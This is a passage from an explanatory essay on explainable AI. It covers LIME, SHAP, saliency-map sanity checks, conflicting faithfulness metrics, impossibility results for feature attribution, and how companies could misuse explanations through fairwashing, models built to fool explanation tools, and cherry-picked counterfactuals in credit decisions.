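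Philosophers of science call such deliberate inaccuracies idealisations, and some are much larger. One model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher accepts that a method like LIME computes a different function from the network it explains and sometimes predicts a different output. But understanding comes in degrees, and on Fleisher's account a person understands why a decision happened if she grasps and can use information about the causal patterns behind it. LIME's simplifications can help her do this. A weighted sum of a few features is short enough to follow, and a weight of zero indicates that a feature made no important difference. LIME also considers only small changes to the input, which are the ones an applicant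 is most likely to be able to make.

Physicists, however, know under what conditions the ideal gas law is roughly accurate. An applicant who sees a zero beside "postcode" does not know whether her postcode made no difference or whether the zero is a mistake because LIME's weighted sum fitted the model badly. Fleisher agrees that explanations must meet the standards scientists apply to their own models, such as making correct predictions, and that many current uses of XAI may fall short. The reply succeeds against the claim that a simplified explanation can never provide understanding, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular method meets those standards.

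### A test with random weights

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods for explaining image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

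In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained a network on these images until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps of the plain gradient, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which measures how sensitive the output is to the network's last convolutional layer and highlights broad regions of the picture. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a combination of it and GradCAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output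 of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

The results for integrated gradients were mixed. This method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image. In one example, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, bore almost no relation to the original as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the reference, so the bird's outline appears regardless of what the network has learned. Someone judging the map by eye could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

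Later work made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Some of its experiments used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On such tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The method's failure in 2018 therefore does not show that it is useless for every task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the original methods passed fully, and that numerical measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked alike.

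*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image model and found that randomising the weights changed the maps greatly. Such a result shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all the interviewees ignored differences in the size of the numbers assigned to features, because LIME and SHAP measure different things, but they were concerned when explanations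 disagreed about the top features, their order or their signs.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order, about 0 when the rankings are unrelated and negative when they tend to be reversed. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the news sentences, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

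On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored large patches of each image. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. How much the methods disagree therefore depends partly on whether they score patches or pixels.

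Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from academia and half from industry, and asked how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of the responses, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they didn't know. The group was small, and the researchers had chosen the pairs to show different levels of agreement. Still, the finding fits the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 47.1% of respondents had chosen a method partly because it was popular, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

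One response to disagreement between explanation methods, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it. This changes the model without settling which explanation of the old one was right, and methods can agree because they share the same error. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in features it treats as missing and how it divides up the features' joint effects, then looks for groups of inputs on which explanations agree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as information about the model and offers a visual tool for investigating the disagreement.

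### Two correct answers for one applicant

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every local additive attribution compares the input with a reference point, whether or not the software shows it. The choice of reference point can reverse the attribution even for a very simple model.

Say a bank calculates a risk score as $2a + b$, where $a$ is the number of missed payments and $b$ is the number of existing loans. An applicant with three missed payments and five loans scores 11. To explain her score, the bank compares her with another customer and works out how much of the difference in their scores comes from each feature.

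| Customer used as reference | Reference score | Due to missed payments | Due to existing loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 missed payments, 1 loan | 5 | 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 1 missed payment, 4 loans | 6 | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

In each row, the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. Her loans are the main reason in one row and her missed payments in the other. SHAP and integrated gradients would both give these numbers if the bank supplied the same reference. The gradient, which uses no reference, is 2 for missed payments and 1 for loans for every applicant, because it measures how much one more missed payment or one more loan changes the score.

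This model is simple and fully visible, but explaining it still requires choosing a reference, so replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one does not remove that choice. With the formula, a person can work out any comparison she likes, but if she receives only the attributions, she depends on whoever chose the reference, and a bank could choose one that suits its interests.

The treatment of missing features matters just as much. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's neighbourhood, in a city where race and neighbourhood match perfectly, and her neighbourhood raises her score by 1 point above the average. If the software fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, her race receives 0 and her neighbourhood 1. If it fills them in with values implied by the known ones, knowing her race alone raises the expected score by the full point, and the Shapley rule gives race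 and neighbourhood 0.5 each. An auditor who wants to know what the model computes needs the first calculation, while the second shows which facts carry the information the model uses. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two calculations agree only when the features are independent. They recommend that researchers report such choices alongside every attribution.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

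An applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a wide range of models, many attributions cannot reliably be used to predict this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline set of reference cases. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

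A model that uses only an applicant's savings might give her an approval score of 0.7, when the average score across the baseline is 0.5. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.2 for savings, whatever the shape of the model. An applicant who sees "savings: +0.2" therefore cannot tell whether saving a little more would raise her score or, because the score has already peaked, lower it.

The proof extends this idea to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant, and any attribution one cares to name, there is a model with both, because one can adjust the model's outputs far from the applicant until the total comes out right. Now suppose that someone must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, by looking at the attribution alone. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and the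 sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the least favourable model. Then for every possible decision rule

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about, which is normally the case. Second, the models under consideration must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a simple continuation made of straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

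The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

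The attributions still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to infer from them what a change would do. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that this does not follow in general.

Several approaches remain reliable. If a model is linear, attributions describe its behaviour correctly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes to the input. The most general approach is to change the input many times and run the model on each version. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. This requires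 running the model, so an auditor with access to a bank's model can do it but an applicant who has only a chart of attributions cannot.

### Same predictions, different reasons

Krishna and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) does the reverse, applying SHAP to different types of model that make the same predictions. The attributions still differ. SHAP may be working properly, since the models may really rely on different features. But a bank's main reason for refusing an applicant could then change when it changes its model, even if the decision and every fact about her stay the same.

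*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate each other, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across equally accurate models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together. One accurate model may rely mostly on income and another, equally accurate, mostly on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. Keeping the ranking both faithful and stable requires giving up completeness and declaring income and rent tied. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

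A bank that wants to explain why it refused an applicant can ignore the other models, because only one model made that decision. But someone who wants to know whether income or rent really affects repayment has to consider them too.

### True of the model and true of the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. For example, they train a network to detect a disease, find out which features it relies on and treat those features as clues to the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference is unjustified even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Researchers assess reliability by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows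 whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the world produces the outcomes.

Their main example is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who examined networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as their training data, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that label a patient's left or right side. To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so the markers helped the networks predict the diagnosis.

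The saliency maps were faithful throughout. They highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy area of lung because the network used both. To recognise that the marker was irrelevant to the disease, the researchers needed to know where the images had come from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at other hospitals exposed the markers, but it cannot expose every false clue. In the same study, patients' positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both datasets. If that held everywhere, a model that detected position and a model that detected disease would make identical predictions for every available patient, so further testing on such patients could not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but researchers would have to create or find that case, for example by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike. They would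 do so only if they already suspected that position was the problem.

Even a model that is right about every possible patient might work differently from the disease, since different mechanisms can produce the same results. A scientist who inferred how the disease works from a faithful explanation of the model would be right only by luck, because they would have the same evidence whether or not the model shared the disease's real structure. Scientists can avoid relying on luck by building known causes into the model from the start, but then they know those causes from earlier research, not from the explanation.

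Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest how something might work if there is independent evidence for the suggestion or a way to test it. They borrow Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model. Physicists test the ideal gas law against gases, but researchers test a LIME explanation against a network, so any understanding it provides is of the network. The same limit applies to interpretable models. The three rules from Florida show exactly how the model makes its predictions, but they do not explain why some people are arrested again.

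A loan applicant mostly needs the truth about the model, because the model's score determines whether she gets the money. If a faithful explanation shows that closing two credit cards would raise her score, she can close them and apply again. Closing them might not make her any more likely to repay, and the bank could find out only by studying borrowers who had done it.

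## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

An applicant who closes two credit cards because of an explanation relies on it being faithful. She can't check it against the correct explanation, because usually nobody knows what that is. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if researchers already knew which inputs mattered to a model, they would not need a method for estimating this.

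How closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give for the same answer is a poor measure of its faithfulness. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, includes texts in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. On its film reviews, LIME matched those passages less well than a method based on attention, the weights a network gives to different words when it combines them, but did better on both of the benchmark's tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) also warns that an explanation may resemble a human one and still do badly on such tests.

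Researchers therefore usually change the input and watch the output. If a model relied on a word, deleting that word should make a difference.

### Three scores for an explanation

*ERASER* uses two scores for rationales. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it sees the whole input $x$. Let $x_R$ be the rationale alone, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input with the rationale removed. Then

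$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a drop in the model's confidence. The sufficiency score should be low, because the model should stay almost as confident when it sees only the rationale, and the comprehensiveness score should be high, because the model should lose confidence when the rationale is removed. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the rationale.

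Both scores can also apply to feature attributions, but someone has to decide how many of the top-ranked words count as the rationale. The benchmark either uses the average number of words that people marked or averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. It presents these scores as a starting point and leaves open how best to measure faithfulness.

Infidelity, a score introduced by *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), uses the attribution's numbers directly. A tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the input, uses the attribution $\phi$ to predict how far the model's score will fall, and squares the error. The average over many changes is

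$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

and lower is better.

The result depends on which changes the tester makes. In the earlier loan example, SHAP gave 0.2 to a low income and 0.3 to a missed payment, which add up to the full 0.5 rise in the applicant's risk. A simpler method would remove one feature at a time and report how far the risk falls, which is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for the missed payment.

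| Attribution (income, missed payment) | Infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time | Infidelity when the test removes both |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (0.2, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Single removals (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.04 |

Each attribution scores perfectly on one test and worse on the other. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods achieve the best possible infidelity score for some choice of changes to the input, so the test designer's choice of changes may determine which method scores best.

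Some tests favour a method even more directly. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks only whether the attributions add up correctly. SHAP always passes this test by design, so passing is no further evidence that its explanations are faithful.

### One applicant, two rankings

Suppose another bank's model scores the case for refusing an applicant with missed payments, high debt and a short credit history. The score is 1 with all three facts, 0.6 with the missed payments alone and 0.3 with the debt alone. It is 0.9 with the debt and the short history, and 0.6 with the missed payments and the short history. The bank wants to name one main reason.

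| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| High debt | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

Missed payments are the better rationale by sufficiency, but debt is better by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. Missed payments are stronger evidence by themselves, but removing them barely changes the model's score, because debt and a short history produce nearly the same score without them. Debt is weak evidence by itself but has a large effect on the score when combined with a short history.

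How useful each reason is to the applicant depends on the bank's cutoff. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, her missed payments alone are enough for a refusal, and fixing only the payments or only the debt would not get her the loan. If it refuses everyone who scores above 0.7, paying off the debt would get her the loan, but clearing the missed payments would not.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity can also conflict with both of these scores. It constructs a four-feature model and three attributions for the same output, and each of the three scores ranks a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict does not depend on erratic model behaviour.

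Such reversals also occur with trained models. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of why a network rated the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on another score, the share of words that a tester must delete, in order of importance, before the model changes its answer. An explanation made by leaving out one word at a time ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other score.

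Faithfulness scores for explanations written in ordinary language also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two of these scores disagreed in 48% of cases on one dataset, averaged over four language models, about whether an explanation was faithful.

### Inputs the model has never seen

All these scores depend on altered inputs, which may look nothing like the data the model learned from. That data is unlikely to include photographs with half their pixels painted grey, or loan applications with a large mortgage and no income. If the output changes, the removed feature may have been important, or the model may be reacting to the unusual input.

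Hooker and colleagues tested how removing pixels affects networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of the ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

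One measure of faithfulness is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. An explanation method first ranks the pixels in every training and test image. Researchers replace the highest-ranked share, from 10% up to 90%, then train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. If the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, but a version that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random choice.

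Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it produces a different network from the one being explained. For example, a bank's model might use only income, in data where rent carries the same information. A faithful explanation would rank income first. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use rent instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a loss of information. They recommend removing features in stages and looking for the point at which accuracy suddenly drops.

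*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that ROAR also rewards blurry saliency maps. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. This is probably because ROAR removes solid patches when the map is blurred, and these hide more of an object than scattered pixels do. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate when a randomly placed rectangle covered half the picture. ROAD, a later version of the test meant to reduce such side effects, had the same weakness.

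### Can researchers find the best score?

One response to the conflicts is to test the scores and keep the most reliable one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes the lack of a known true rationale as a main obstacle to comparing them. Researchers have mostly used indirect tests instead.

Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods, such as LIME, with random numbers, and counted how often each score rated the real explanation as more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. Averaged over two types of model, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher about 76% of the time and sufficiency about 74%. A score that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the answer did so about 9% of the time, because deleting one word usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the two explanations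 tie.

The study recommends comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also much faster to compute than some of the alternatives, and it gives good grounds for rejecting the top-word score. But telling a real explanation from random numbers is easier than choosing between SHAP and LIME. Two scores can be equally good at rejecting random explanations and still disagree about real ones, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did for the applicant with missed payments and debt.

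*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool that checks whether a score behaves consistently. It first adds noise to the input or the model's weights, but too little to change the prediction. A reliable score should stay about the same and rank the explanation methods in the same order. MetaQuantus then adds enough noise to change the prediction, which should make a reliable score clearly worse. The tool combines four measurements of this behaviour into a number between 0 and 1.

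None of the ten scores tested on ImageNet reached 1. Pixel-flipping, a faithfulness score that removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the output, averaged 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the total attribution of a group of pixels with the fall in output when they are removed, averaged 0.48. Under slight noise, faithfulness correlation left a method in the same place in the ranking only about a third of the time, which is about as often as random rankings would, since the test involved three explanation methods.

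A score can rank explanation methods consistently without measuring faithfulness. In the ImageNet test, the most consistent rankings came from a complexity score, which measures how widely an attribution spreads its values over the pixels. Its ranking of the methods did not change under slight noise, but a concentrated map can still misrepresent the model. Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable score may not measure what its users want to know.

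In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four faithfulness measures on a case where the right explanation is known. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its output by checking one pixel after another, so anyone can list the pixels it used. They treated this list, with a number for each pixel's importance, as a perfect explanation and scored it with each measure.

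| Score | Perfect result | Average on black backgrounds | Average on textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the scores are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Part of their evidence supports this well. The tests remove pixels by painting them black, which looks out of place on a textured background but not on a black one. Three of the four scores did much worse on the textured images, as expected if unfamiliar inputs were distorting them.

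The results on black backgrounds are harder to interpret. The list of pixels is certainly correct, but the importance numbers measure how well each check sorted the training images, not how much the output for one image would change if a particular pixel changed. A tree may check a pixel and give the same output whichever way the check goes. Faithfulness correlation tests whether the importance numbers track changes in the output, so a less-than-perfect score would then be justified even though the list of pixels is correct.

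### What does the explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of these conflicts have the same source. They describe a test of faithfulness as having three components. One is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the tester sets beside the original. Another is a rule for assessing each comparison, which determines what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The last is a way of combining the assessments into a single number. In symbols,

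$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution from which the tester draws each comparison $\omega$, $\ell$ is the rule for assessing it and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results.

| Score | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the change in the model's score | Average |
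| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The model's score stays high | One comparison only |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the rationale | The model's score falls | One comparison only |

Eight published scores can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

The paper then considers three possible sources of disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors, or they might share a general idea that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues favour the last account and call faithfulness an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation must make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but an explanation such as "missed payments" leaves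 the exact claim unclear. It could mean that missed payments were enough to produce the refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. Sufficiency tests the first claim, and comprehensiveness tests the second.

This explains the loan reversal well. If two procedures estimate the same quantity, a reliability test like MetaQuantus can identify the noisier one, which a bank should avoid. But it can't determine whether an applicant needs to know which fact was enough for a refusal or which fact the refusal depended on, because that depends on how she will use the explanation.

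The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. The framework allows only tests based on the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so it is unsurprising that these tests share a standard of accuracy. The paper mentions another possible standard, that an explanation must match the model's internal computation, but none of the eight scores measures this. The omission matters more to a scientist who wants to know how a network works than to a loan applicant, who mainly needs to know how the score responds to facts about her.

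### How one bank chose its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to the notices American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. In 2022 Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing those reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

The procedure groups related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile the bank would approve. Baseline Shapley, a form of Shapley value, divides the difference among the factors, and those with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing, from all notices of a fixed length, the one with the highest value on a version of faithfulness correlation. The bank therefore implicitly tests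 faithfulness when it selects reasons, and they examine two of the choices involved in that test.

A refusal notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, which favours using someone who only just qualified as the reference profile. An applicant with six years of credit history may have a short history compared with the bank's best customers, but one as long as that of many people it barely accepts. The official guidance on these notices lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the published illustration uses a much stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile for each feature.

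Deciding what to do is harder when factors act together. In the paper's example, an applicant's score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Share under Baseline Shapley | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
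|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but improving either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her use of credit incorrectly, the notice would not prompt her to check the record.

Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help doesn't always work. Suppose an applicant loses 4 points if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Fixing only one would restore no points, so this method would give neither factor any importance, even though together they account for the 4-point loss. Baseline Shapley would attribute 2 points to each.

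The guidance does not resolve the matter. It requires accurate reasons but lets lenders choose among methods and does not make them describe how a factor counted against the applicant. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is sensible when accounting for the whole score. But the notices are also supposed to help people improve their applications and correct errors, and the division can hide the fact most useful for that purpose. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, but they ask institutions to report and justify the choices behind their tests of faithfulness. An auditor who knew how the bank divided joint effects could then look for applicants whose notices had left out the factor most worth checking.

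## How can explanations be misused?

A bank's refusal notice may omit the factor most worth checking because of how the bank's method divides joint effects among factors. A bank with something to hide could also omit that factor deliberately. Readers can misuse explanations too, since information that helps an applicant understand a model may help someone else copy it, cheat it or learn about the people in its training data.

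### Presenting an unfair model as fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) consider how a company might use fairwashing when a group of people complains about its model's decisions. The company could reply with a short list of rules that matches most of those decisions but treats men and women, or people of different races, more equally than the model does.

The researchers tried this on two public datasets. One model predicted which people in a 1994 US census sample earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted which offenders in Florida would reoffend. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, so 0 means equal rates.

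| Prediction | Gap in the model | Gap in the substitute rules | Decisions the rules match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most influential feature in the income model but the least influential in the rules that supposedly explained it. Individual complaints were even easier to answer this way. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who had received unfavourable income predictions from a model that treated the sexes unequally in their part of the data. For each woman, they found rules that gave the same prediction but showed no gap between the sexes.

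A high rate of agreement does little to prevent this. Suppose a bank approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women. Rules that approve the same people and another 70 women would match 96.5% of the bank's decisions, yet they would show a gap of 6 percentage points between the approval rates for men and women instead of 13. An auditor with the full list of decisions could quickly see that all the mismatches are women whom the bank refused, but an applicant knows only her own result.

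The 2019 explanations matched the model's decisions slightly less well for new people than for the people who had complained, which might have helped an auditor detect them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can also justify later decisions about other people and can carry over to other models. They propose measuring how much unfairness can vary among explanations that closely match a given model. If it varies widely, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair.

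A dishonest company can also design its model to fool a standard explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using data on Florida defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. Their models decided real cases solely by race or gender, yet LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as most important for every test case about defendants and communities, and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. The simplest version of the deception removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while another version did so in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets where the researchers tried it.

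The models that deceived SHAP also agreed with the openly discriminatory ones on only 75% to 91% of test cases, so the disguise changed some of their decisions. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so an auditor who used both methods would have caught them. These laboratory demonstrations with extreme models show that an innocent-looking chart proves little if the company that supplies it also built the model. They do not measure how often companies do anything similar.

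### Choosing the convenient explanation

A bank may be able to misuse explanations without lying about the facts, because different explanation methods give different answers and several may be defensible. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared ten algorithms for finding counterfactuals on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only the amount of other investments. A third changed every feature, including sex. By switching algorithms, the lender could have included any feature in the explanation.

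The lender could also adjust an algorithm's settings, or rerun one that involves chance until it produced a convenient result. Software that generates counterfactuals may let the user choose which features can change, and a bank has a good reason to exclude sex and race, since advice to change them is useless. But with those features excluded, no counterfactual will show that the model discriminates.

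Goethals and colleagues describe three motives for choosing one explanation over another. A company may want to avoid liability, as when the maker of a self-driving car picks an explanation that blames the other driver. It may want to promote a belief. An organisation that favours stricter immigration rules could explain a model of successful integration by citing immigrants' language skills and leaving out government support. Or it may want to make money. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have won them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation.

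Their main remedy is to have governments, rather than companies, decide which explanation method to use in each situation, after consulting the people affected. Independent auditors would check compliance. Until governments agree on the methods, companies would have to disclose their method and its settings. This would stop a bank from changing methods from one applicant to the next.

However, Goethals and colleagues expect that no method will be best everywhere, so a fixed rule would sometimes require a poor one. A dishonest bank would also know which method it had to manipulate. For example, the models that Slack and colleagues designed to defeat LIME would pass if the rule specified LIME but fail if it specified SHAP. A regulator could reduce this risk by running additional, unannounced tests.

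Another remedy is to give the applicant several explanations, so that she depends less on the bank's selection. She would then have more to read and compare, and the bank would disclose more about its model.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the value of an explanation depends on whether the person giving it and the person receiving it want the same thing. Developers debugging their own model share a goal, and they benefit from having several explanations because each may reveal a different fault. But a bank that has refused an applicant has an incentive to give her an explanation she cannot use to challenge the decision.

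An explanation can help someone who is refused a loan contest the decision, or succeed next time, only if it is true. But Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, only various ways of summarising its behaviour. In German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have changed the decision) for each person. The law cannot require the bank to give the correct explanation if there isn't one, so the bank is free to choose which explanation to give.

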